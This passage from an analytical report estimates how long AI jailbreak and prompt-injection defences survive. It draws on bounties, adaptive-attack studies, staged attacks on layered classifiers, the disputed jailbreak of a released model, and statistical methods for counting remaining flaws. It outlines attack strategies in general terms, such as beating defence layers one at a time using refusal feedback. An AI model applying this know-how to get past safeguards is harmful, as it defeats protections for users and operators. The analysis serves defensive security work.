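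The gain in robustness is much less certain. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, its 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. At the exchange classifier's rate, that chance would be 48%. The evidence therefore moderately favours the final system over the oldest one but barely distinguishes it from the two in between.

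Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, showed participants the old questions with their marking lists, and raised the reward for universal attacks while cutting it for partial ones. The marking lists made the attackers' job easier. The lower reward for partial attacks gave them less reason to submit a method that answered six or seven questions, and those methods count towards the vulnerability rate.

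Minimum discovery time is the weakest of the measures. The final system has the highest minimum of the four, 30 hours, but testers found only one vulnerability in it, so its minimum is the time that one took to find. When testers find 13 vulnerabilities, the shortest discovery time will usually be low even if the typical vulnerability is as hard to find as the final system's. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query for the related reason that the other measures depend more on how much testing a system gets.

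### Published defences under adaptive attack

Most developers of defences don't have 1,700 hours of human attacks to draw on, and instead test against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other groups attacked 12 published defences, adapting their method to each one. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

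| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of fixed or weaker attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | As low as 1% for Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 0% to 28% with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% for PIGuard, 90% or more for the others |
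| Checks using a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Near zero for Data Sentinel | Every case for Data Sentinel, up to 95% for MELON |

The checks in the last row rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel, for instance, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while it processes a piece of text, and flags the text if the model fails to do so. Secrecy did little to protect MELON. An automated attack with no information about its design succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full information succeeded 95% of the time.

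Testing with a fixed list of attacks may not show whether a defence works. Every fixed attack in the comparison failed against an undefended GPT-5 Mini, but an adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. A developer who added a useless filter to that model and tested it only with the fixed attacks could have reported that none succeeded.

The query counts are more useful for a forecast. In the prompt-injection tests, a program proposed an attack and revised it based on the agent's response, up to 800 times per scenario. Nasr and colleagues recorded the median number of queries needed for the first success and the share of ordinary tasks the agent could still complete with the defence in place.

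| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Attack success | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: tasks completed | Attack success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% | 13 | 72% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% | 14 | 76% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% | 14 | 75% | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% | 21 | 77% | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% | 22 | 61% | 56% | 76 |
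| MELON | 58% | 89% | 20 | 66% | 71% | 110 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% | 30 | 42% | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% | 46 | 54% | 49% | 82 |

On Gemini, the two prompt-based defences barely reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, and they added one query to the attack. PIGuard multiplied the number of queries the attacker needed by three and a half, but the agent then completed only about half as many tasks as before. At one query a minute, the extra queries would delay the attacker by 33 minutes.

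These medians leave out every scenario in which the search failed, so they understate the effort. With Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini, the median was 73.5 queries among successful searches, but the search succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. If the failures are counted as censored at 800 queries, the median over all scenarios is above 800.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether someone with ample resources could break each defence, and didn't try to measure the least effort needed. Some of their attacks also used information that a member of the public might lack, such as a filter's confidence score. The human attackers in their study had less information but succeeded more often. In a comparison on 29 scenarios that people and the program both attempted, more than 500 contest participants collectively succeeded in all 29, while the program succeeded in 69%.

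Earlier in 2025, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues) had reported a similar result for eight defences against prompt injection. Adaptive attacks got past each defence more than half the time. A trained detector that had caught 61% of the original attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on another. But both agents ran on small models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the attacker had access to the internals of the models and the defences. The result applies best to open-weight models and downloadable detectors, because outsiders can't attack a closed model in the same way.

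### Trying again and learning

The experiments of Talokar and colleagues did not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of extra tries. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separated the two in *Adaptive Adversaries*. They had three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attack one another in 21 scenarios, such as protecting a password or judging a conference paper. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started afresh each time.

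In the first round, attackers succeeded 0% of the time against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, success rose to 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% respectively. (Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML.) Repetition alone could nearly explain the Gemini result, since 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. But in a separate test on three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same number of tries and no memory won none. This is strong evidence that learning matters, at least in those scenarios.

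Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses, which the overall rates don't show. With 60 contests per model, attackers got the password out of Opus 30 times, GPT-5.4 6 times and Gemini 3 times. In the conference scenario, they fooled Gemini 26 times, GPT-5.4 once and Opus never. An operator should look at the result for the task its own application performs. When forecasting the first bypass, the worst scenario matters much more than the average.

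Simple changes to the defence helped unevenly. Adding a paragraph that told the model to trust the original task over later additions cut attackers' success from 40.7% to 25.9% across six scenarios. It stopped every previously successful attack in the conference scenario but none of those on the password. In another test, giving the defender a memory of the conversation cut success from 57.4% to 31.5%, but an attacker who can open a new session can clear that memory.

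These rates are far lower than the 90% or more that Nasr and colleagues reported, largely because the attacker had 15 rounds rather than 800 queries. Even against GPT-5 Mini without a defence, their search needed a median of 58 queries, so a 15-round test would have missed most of its successes. Jain and colleagues chose 15 rounds to save computing, and the success rate was still rising when they stopped.

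### Layers that fail together, or one at a time

Stacked defences lose most of their strength if an attacker can defeat them one at a time. If three independent layers each stop 95% of attempts, getting through all three at once takes 8,000 attempts on average. If the attacker can see which layer stopped an attempt and solve the layers separately, the average falls to 60.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) placed one classifier before an open model with 14 billion parameters and another after it. They let the pair refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most applications could tolerate. A standard attack that tried 40 rephrasings per request never succeeded on a set of clearly harmful requests, but an attack that targeted the components in stages succeeded on 71% of them.

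The attack took 507 hours to develop on a high-end graphics processor, which would cost about $1,500 at an assumed $3 an hour. The attackers could tell which component had refused, so the researchers recommend making all refusals look alike. That should help, but it doesn't fully restore the multiplied difficulty of having several components. Jailbreaks developed on a different set of classifiers, with no feedback from the target's stages, succeeded on 33% of the requests after 15 processor-hours. Those jailbreaks wouldn't have worked against classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it, as Anthropic's do, but the same component-by-component approach exposed vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.

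A new layer of defence adds more protection if it works from different information than the existing layers. Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers to see how far the layers shared weaknesses. Two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with the external classifier it was paired with. Combining the probe with that classifier therefore stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones, and it took less compute.

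A forecaster most needs to know how often the second layer fails on attacks that have beaten the first, and the comparison doesn't measure this. Two classifiers can disagree often about ordinary attacks and still both miss the rare ones that matter. Nasr and colleagues combined several filters and found that adaptive attacks still got through.

Some defences look layered, but their miss rates don't multiply. In a two-stage cascade, the second classifier examines only what the first one flags, so an attack that the first misses never reaches the second. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5% of those it sees, about 7% get through. Two independent classifiers with the same miss rates would let through 0.1% if both examined everything. Designers compensate by having the first stage flag very freely. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage in the two-stage version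 of Cunningham and colleagues, and 5.5% in their final system. The cascade's main benefit is that it uses little compute, and a forecaster shouldn't count it as two obstacles.

### Limiting what the agent can do

All these defences try to recognise or resist attacks, so their protection depends on how inventive the attacker is. Another approach accepts that any text the model reads may mislead it, and limits the possible consequences.

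Suppose an employee asks the travel agency's assistant to find a customer's flight date in an email and add it to a calendar. An ordinary agent reads the email before deciding what to do next, so a hidden instruction can make it issue a refund. In a plan-then-execute design, the system fixes the steps from the employee's request before it opens the email. Text in the email can supply the date, but it can't add a refund to the plan. Designs of this kind include CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, Tool Filter and IPIGuard.

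Nasr and colleagues left these three out of their experiments because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Rewording or repeating an attack does not change that. For the actions such a design rules out, the rate λ is zero apart from ordinary software faults, and a thousand attackers are no more dangerous than one. No classifier or training method in these tests has a comparable guarantee.

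Fixing the plan in advance does not prevent every attack. The email can still contain a false date, which the assistant will enter in the calendar. The design also does not prevent jailbreaks, because the attacker in a jailbreak is the user who makes the request. And the software has to work as intended. Cunningham and colleagues found during their tests that faults in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were.

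These designs rule out tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. "Deal with the complaints in the inbox" is one example, since nobody can plan the steps before opening the messages. Nasr and colleagues judge that the designs suit a limited range of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent gets done. The loss might be small for an assistant that looks up bookings, but one that handles complaints could be unable to do most of its job, and the defence would then fail the usefulness limits on its first day.

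A narrower limit often sacrifices less functionality. The £50 cap on refunds still allows all smaller ones, and it limits the damage from a bypass without making the first bypass any harder. A hundred improper refunds a week can cost the agency at most £5,000, so it can tolerate a shorter lifetime for the defences around refunds.

### Few attackers, short tests and prizes

Where the operator can't rule an action out, it must still estimate λ from tests, and the people in those tests differ from the public. They are usually more skilled, and they may get help that real attackers lack. For example, the marking lists in Anthropic's bounty let participants check their progress at once, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn whether they were any good. Both differences make an hour of testing harsher on the defences than an hour of public use.

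A few experts, however, will miss methods that a varied crowd finds, and giving the same experts more hours only partly makes up for this. In the 29 scenarios of Nasr and colleagues, the best individual who attempted them all succeeded in 75%, and the participants together succeeded in 100%. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern when they pooled the results of three attacking models, which had 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model had found alone, though with three times as many contests.

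McKenzie and colleagues warn that a time-limited exercise with human attackers could also severely overestimate security, because the attackers may never build the specialised attack that works. Their own staged attack needed software that a bounty hunter might not bother to write. The experts outside Anthropic's bounty who broke the two-stage version did use automated tools.

Testers also choose the targets. A system that has withstood 1,700 hours of questions about weapons may fail within minutes on requests its developer cared less about. The institute found such a gap within a single model, with times of 5 hours and 10 minutes. A day of testing on refunds would be more useful to the agency than another thousand hours on chemistry.

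When testers are paid by result, the likely reward determines how long they keep trying. Participants spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final system and found one partial weakness. Even if that had earned the top prize of $35,000, it would have averaged about $20 an hour across all participants, which is not much for skilled security work. Some of the best attackers probably stopped early or never started, and we can't tell from the test how much of the result is due to their absence and how much to the strength of the defence. A fraudster whose method yields £5,000 a week in refunds would make more than Anthropic's top prize within two months, and so has good reason to carry on long after a bounty hunter has given up.

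## What happened when defences met the public

Public demos, contests and launches have a start date and are open to anyone, so they can show how many days a defence survived, which tests before release usually can't. There are few such events, though, and several ended before anyone had found a universal jailbreak.

### A week of open attack

On 3 February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demo of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by its classifiers. Visitors had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic reported that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and that four participants did on the sixth and seventh. It judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's jailbreak borderline. That participant fed the model parts of the last answer and made substantial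 changes for some other questions. The remaining two got all eight answers with methods that didn't meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak.

The defence therefore lasted between five and seven days if only a universal bypass counts as failure. Partial bypasses came much sooner, since 339 people passed at least the first question, but Anthropic did not publish the date of the first such bypass.

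Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demo. Anthropic counted only them in its main results because it wanted to measure performance against people with some experience of jailbreaking. In all, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. One universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours is nearly three times the rate of one in 10,000, and both rates have flaws. The higher rate leaves out the failed effort of everyone who didn't pass the first question, so it overstates how quickly an average visitor would succeed. But many of those visitors probably tried the demo for only a few minutes, so their hours are weak evidence about a determined attacker. With only one discovery, the choice between the two counts is a small part of the uncertainty. On the 3,700-hour count, the 95% confidence interval runs from one discovery per 660 hours to one per 146,000.

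The demo is often compared with the earlier bounty, in which 183 active participants found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours. The difference in results does not show that the classifiers had become weaker, because at an average rate of one discovery per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour test has a 44% chance of finding nothing.

Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week. A company defending a real product could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated its defences during the attacks. The demo measured how long one fixed defence lasted, and a maintained one might have lasted longer.

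### Contests and bounties

Older contests had more participants and weaker defences. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues described one of the first in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023). More than 2,800 people sent over 600,000 prompts to three models, trying to make them ignore their instructions. The defences were mostly wording in the prompt and simple input filters, arranged in ten levels of difficulty. Contestants solved every level except the last.

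In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan worked with UK AISI to run a contest in attacking AI agents. Zou, Lin and colleagues reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents, and that over 60,000 attempts, or about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. If the attempts had been spread evenly over the month and the agents, each agent would have faced about two a minute and failed within roughly a quarter of an hour. Attempts surely came in bursts, and some agents were much harder to break than others, but the time to a first bypass was clearly very short.

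The table puts these cases beside Anthropic's own bounties and the first public release of Claude Fable 5.

| Case | Defence | Attackers | Effort | First partial bypass | First universal bypass | Who confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Prompt instructions, simple filters | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 prompts | Undated | Not measured; last level censored | Organisers |
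| Anthropic bounty, 2024 | Prototype classifiers | 183 active | Over 3,000 hours in two months | Undated | Censored | Anthropic |
| Anthropic demo, February 2025 | Classifiers, unchanged for a week | 339, among 13,960 visitors | 3,700 hours, among over 10,000 | Undated | Day 6 or 7 | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan contest, March–April 2025 | 22 agents | Nearly 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Undated, probably very early | Not measured | Organisers |
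| Anthropic bounty, reported January 2026 | Probe and classifier | Bounty participants | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | 30 hours of the finder's own work | Censored | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5, 9–12 June 2026 | Several classifiers, refusal training, monitoring | General public | Unknown | Within 3 days | Censored after 3 days | Anthropic, which called the bypass minor |

Only one row has a date for a universal jailbreak, so nobody can draw a survival curve from this table. The rows are also a selection. The bounty reported in January 2026 was the last of four rounds, and participants in the first round found four universal jailbreaks in an earlier design. A forecaster who used only the latest round of each programme would be comparing defences whose developers had already fixed the faults found in earlier rounds.

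In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks, and it later made a similar offer for GPT-5. Participants had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. These bounties may teach OpenAI a great deal, but outside forecasters can tell how long the defences lasted only if the company publishes the hours and dates. Outside the bounties, CNAS reports that government testers at UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026.

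### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 went to the public. If Fable 5's classifiers detected a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, the older model Opus 4.8 answered instead.

Anthropic said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it called the safety margin, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still get nothing harmful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report released with the model, described breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

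Within 48 hours, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken Fable 5. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic disputed the claim. The company said that the method coaxed the model into continuing after a refusal, which works on nearly all LLMs, but did not disable the separate classifiers. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. A review of recent usage found no sign that anybody had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

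The point about the source of the outputs is plausible. A user who sets off a classifier gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of a helpful answer doesn't prove that Fable 5 wrote it. But Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, using logs that outsiders cannot check. The two sides also defined a bypass differently. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* notes that security researchers often count any method that produces restricted output, even if it works inconsistently. By that definition, getting Fable 5 to answer requests it was trained to refuse was a bypass, even if the answers had little value.

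The suspension followed the separate report from Amazon's researchers. Fable 5 had found software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

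Accounts of the days before the order differ. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a codebase and fix any flaws. CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon "and several other companies" had jailbroken the model, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Neither account establishes what Anthropic knew and when, so it is unclear whether the company had a fair chance to fix the bypass before the order.

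Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with other models. Several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. This is fairly strong evidence that these outputs gave an attacker little new. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have made Fable 5 produce, since a report contains only the examples its researchers chose to try.

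The fix was a new classifier trained on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The new classifier's block rate of over 99% covers only the reported technique, so it can't be used to forecast how soon somebody will find another. Even with that technique, if each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help a cyberattacker, in which case repetition would gain nothing. The block rate therefore matters less than how useful those answers are, for which Anthropic gave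 no figure.

### Severity and the date of failure

The dispute over Fable 5 led Anthropic to publish its draft severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Reviewers score a jailbreak on capability gain over existing tools, breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then add up the scores. The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise, for instance if no fix is likely soon.

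Going by Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would have a capability gain of zero, because other public models could do the same. The three days in June therefore count as a failure when forecasting the first bypass of any kind, but as a censored survival when forecasting the first bypass at CJS-3 or above.

The level of a jailbreak can also change while the method stays the same. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and gets the full score once it is public. A defence may therefore fail at CJS-3 on the day somebody posts an old method to a forum. Capability gain can fall as other tools catch up.

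The rules can also change. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and the model's *System Card* (2026) states that every user is allowed to use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Much of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was permitted by September. An operator who wants to compare the lifetimes of defences across versions has to set the list of forbidden results at the start and keep it unchanged, or a change of policy will look like an improvement in the defence.

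The same system card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This result comes from testing before release, so it adds no days of public survival, and it does not rule out a jailbreak at CJS-3. Another obvious problem is that the developer is grading its own product's failures on a scale it drafted during a dispute about one of them. Independent reviewers could apply the same four axes, and the travel agency could write its own version based on money lost through improper refunds.

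### Two claims from July 2026

In July 2026 a safety researcher announced a prompt template that worked as a universal jailbreak on models from several labs. The researcher published the results but withheld the template, and had started reporting it in September 2025 to affected labs that had a reporting channel.

Withholding the template was sensible, because publishing it would have given everyone a working method. But without it, outsiders could not repeat the test. The public claim therefore rests on the researcher's word, and a forecaster can only estimate the probability that it is true.

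Its dates are still useful. If the template already worked in September 2025, dating its discovery from the announcement puts it about ten months too late. A model released in November 2025 and vulnerable to that template from the start would then have a recorded lifetime of eight months but a true lifetime of zero.

The other claim concerns a repair that may not have held. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, a researcher working with the CERT security group at Carnegie Mellon University described seven jailbreaks in July. Two worked on Claude. He reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock-market flotation in November, he tried one again with the same prompts and says it worked. He also says Anthropic has not answered his messages.

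This account comes from only one side. If it is accurate, the fix may never have worked, or it may have worked in July and stopped working after a later update. The repaired defence's lifetime would be very different in each case. A "resolved" status in a bug tracker records the company's opinion on one date, so someone has to rerun the old attack before counting the time since then as survival.

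### How the record misleads

Davies of UK AISI observed that jailbreaking looks very easy on Twitter and may look really hard in company papers. Part of that contrast comes from who reports what, and a forecaster can estimate how much each reporting habit shifts the estimate of how long a defence will survive.

Suppose a group of similar applications is in public use for a combined 1,000 days. Attackers find ten genuine bypasses, and the operators repair each one immediately. The true rate is one bypass per 100 days of use.

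Five false claims that nobody checks would raise the count to 15 bypasses, or one per 67 days, and make the defences look a third weaker than they are. Something like this happened with Fable 5. The security writer Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days" and said no more about it. Sources even disagree about the cause of the suspension. The security vendor 0DIN attributed it to the viral jailbreak by Pliny, whereas Anthropic and CNAS trace it to the report from Amazon.

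Throwing out every unconfirmed claim has the opposite effect. If outsiders had reproduced only six of the ten genuine bypasses, a strict forecaster would calculate one bypass per 167 days. Giving unconfirmed claims partial weight is better. The example has nine such claims, four genuine and five false. A forecaster who believed that 40% of unconfirmed claims are genuine would count them as 3.6 bypasses, add the six confirmed ones and get one per 104 days. Estimating that percentage is hard because somebody would have to go back and test a sample of old claims.

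Defences seem to last longer than they do when people keep bypasses private. If the finders of five of the ten bypasses kept quiet, the apparent rate would be one per 200 days, and the estimated lifetime would be twice the true one. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reported that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim had built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. A bypass has to work before anyone can build a product on it, so such a report appears after the defence has failed, perhaps months after.

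False claims and secret bypasses do not cancel out for the travel agency, because false claims mostly concern famous chatbots, while the agency's most likely attackers are secretive fraudsters. The agency should expect its record to overstate how long its defences last, and should look for bypasses in its refund accounts as well as on forums.

Fame affects how much people attack a system as well as what gets reported. Anthropic's demo drew more than 10,000 hours of attack in a week. If the travel agency attracted 50 hours a week, it would take nearly four years to face the same effort, so an identical defence could last about 200 times as long in calendar days. Copying "five to seven days" from the demo into the agency's forecast would greatly overestimate how much attack the agency faces. It could also greatly overestimate the agency's defence, since few travel agencies have anything like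 Anthropic's classifiers. The forecaster should start with the demo's rate per attacker-hour, adjust it for the weaker defence, and then estimate how many hours of attack the agency will attract.

Small applications that fail within hours of release rarely get into the news, so the public cases come mostly from companies with large safety teams. Even among those companies' models, the amount of testing varies. 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, but described the 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut its testing short. The drop is large enough that Fable 5 was probably harder to bypass, but estimating how much harder would require the number of attempts on each model.

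Prizes change how hard people try. Anthropic's February 2025 demo offered no money when it opened, and TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quoted a Twitter user who objected that the community was doing the company's work "with no reward". On the third day Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. The first full passes came on the sixth day. The money may have made them happen sooner, or the attackers may have needed that long to learn how the classifiers behaved.

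If a prize triples the hours people spend attacking each day but doesn't attract more skilled attackers, the defence lasts a third as many days but the same number of attacker-hours. If the prize also attracts better attackers, both figures fall. An operator that doesn't expect breaking its defence to be worth $20,000 to anyone should therefore assume that the defence will last more days than it would in a contest.

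A prize for the first success also leaves the other participants with much less reason to continue once someone has won. Anthropic paid the two others who passed all eight levels, bringing the total to $55,000, but it decided to do so only after the demo, so nobody could have counted on the money. Such a contest can therefore date the first bypass reasonably well but probably undercounts later ones.

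## How attackers learn from each other and from machines

The formula for a crowd counts a thousand people working for one hour as a thousand hours of separate work. That count can be too high, because attackers read the same forums and start with the same ideas, so many of their hours repeat work that has already failed. It can also be too low, because once one person posts a working method, everybody else can use it within minutes.

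Both effects appear in fuzzing, a kind of software testing in which machines feed a program generated inputs until something breaks. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes an empirical law from Böhme and colleagues. Twice as many machines find the same bugs twice as fast, but the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of bugs to be found in a given time. The law assumes that machines neither gain nor lose by running together. In the *UltraFuzz* experiments, coordinated machines sped up the search by more than their number alone would predict.

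### Effective attacker-hours

Effective attacker-hours are the total hours spent attacking, after discounting work that repeats what others have already tried. Suppose a thousand people each spend ten hours attacking the travel agency's assistant, and each spends the first two hours on the same list of published prompts. The raw total is 10,000 hours. After one person has tried the list, the other 999 gain very little by repeating it, apart from the chance that the model answers differently, so the effective total is about 8,000 hours. The effective total replaces Nt in the crowd formula.

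An operator has to start with the total hours people spent using the system, which server logs don't record directly. For Anthropic's first bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided time into blocks of equal length and counted a participant as active in any block with at least one query. They chose the block length that best matched the hours participants reported in a survey, though people may overstate their hours. Most users of a public product aren't attacking it, so its operator also has to correct for their hours. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that even in conversations from contests at the hacker conference DEF CON, most of an inspected sample were general questions or tests of what the system could do.

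The share of independent work can then come from duplicate reports:

effective hours = raw hours × (different flaws reported ÷ all reports)

In bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report software flaws, 30–40% of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). At that rate, 10,000 raw hours would count as 6,000 to 7,000 effective hours.

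This estimate is rough because it assumes that people repeat failures as often as successes. They probably repeat failures more often, since hardly anyone publishes what didn't work. But if a defence has only a few flaws, people working separately will find the same ones without copying, and the formula will discount too much.

The independent share also depends on who is attacking. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) found that one person's chance of finding another new bug in the same bounty programme falls sharply, so ten hours from a newcomer are usually worth more than ten extra hours from a veteran. New programmes also drew submissions away from existing ones. If jailbreakers behave the same way, the agency may face fewer attacks whenever a famous chatbot gets a new model, at least until attackers start using the methods found there against the agency.

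### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap in the flaws that different finders report can also show how many flaws nobody has found yet. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two teams test the agency's assistant separately. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team therefore found 6 of the first team's 20, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws, its 15 must come from a total of 50. In general,

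N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each team found and m is the number they share. The teams found 29 different flaws between them, so about 21 remain. If the agency repaired all 29 and hired another team as good as the first, which found 40% of the total, that team would probably find about eight more with the same amount of work.

The simple formula is biased in small samples. Chapman's correction, (n₁+1)(n₂+1)/(m+1) − 1, gives an estimate of 47 flaws. The uncertainty is large because only six flaws are in common, and an approximate 95% interval runs from the 29 already found to nearly 70.

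The interval also assumes that the teams worked independently and that every flaw was equally easy to find. If both teams started from the same forum posts, their overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Bounty hunters avoid methods that somebody has probably reported, since duplicates earn nothing, and this makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a similar overestimate in citation counting. One list contained citations by label and the other contained citations by name, and the lists overlapped little because an author needs only one of the two.

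Unequal difficulty can cause a much larger error. If the assistant had 24 easy flaws, which each team finds half the time, and 160 hard ones, of which the first team finds 5% and the second 2%, the teams would again find about 20 and 15 flaws, with 6 in common. The formula would again give about 50, although the true number would be 184. An estimate of 50 is therefore best read as the number of flaws that teams like these could find without much more work.

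When many people search for flaws, a forecaster can estimate how many exist from the number that only one or two people reported. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, gives a lower bound of n + a²/(2b), where n is the number of flaws found so far, a is the number reported by exactly one person, and b is the number reported by exactly two. If a contest turned up 100 flaws, 50 of them reported by only one person each and 20 by two, at least 162 probably exist.

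All these estimates depend on what counts as the same flaw. If the agency treats two prompts with slightly different wording as separate flaws, the two teams might have only one flaw in common, and the estimate would rise from 50 to 300. The agency should group prompts by the weakness they exploit, ideally by checking whether one repair stops them all.

### From discovery to wide use

Finding a method and getting many people to use it take different amounts of time. A simple model of the second step is the logistic curve, in which the number of users grows by a fixed percentage at first and then slows as the method runs out of new people to reach. If one person starts using a method and K people would eventually want it, the number of users after t days is

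A(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt))

where r is the initial growth rate per day.

In the agency's case, improper refunds reached a hundred a week on day 55, 15 days after the public post on day 40. That fits a curve in which the method has 1,000 potential users, each user gets one refund a week, and the number of users initially doubles every 2.2 days. On that curve, the method would have 100 users after 15 days, 500 after 22 and 900 after 29. If people shared it only with trusted friends and the number of users doubled every 20 days, reaching 100 users would take 136 days.

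Doubling the number of independent attackers would halve the expected time to discovery but do little to shorten the 15 days of adoption. Keeping a method secret mainly delays its adoption, although it may also slow later discoveries by people who would have built on the method. Secrecy also keeps the method from the defender, so a small group may be able to use it for much longer.

### Jailbreaks shared online

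The most detailed record of this kind of spread comes from ChatGPT's first year. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in open datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks. The often-quoted 131 jailbreak "communities" are clusters of prompts with similar wording, and a single person could contribute to several.

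Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak, 79% did so just once. Only 28 kept posting and refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. Counting all 803 as equally active would considerably overstate the number of regular attackers.

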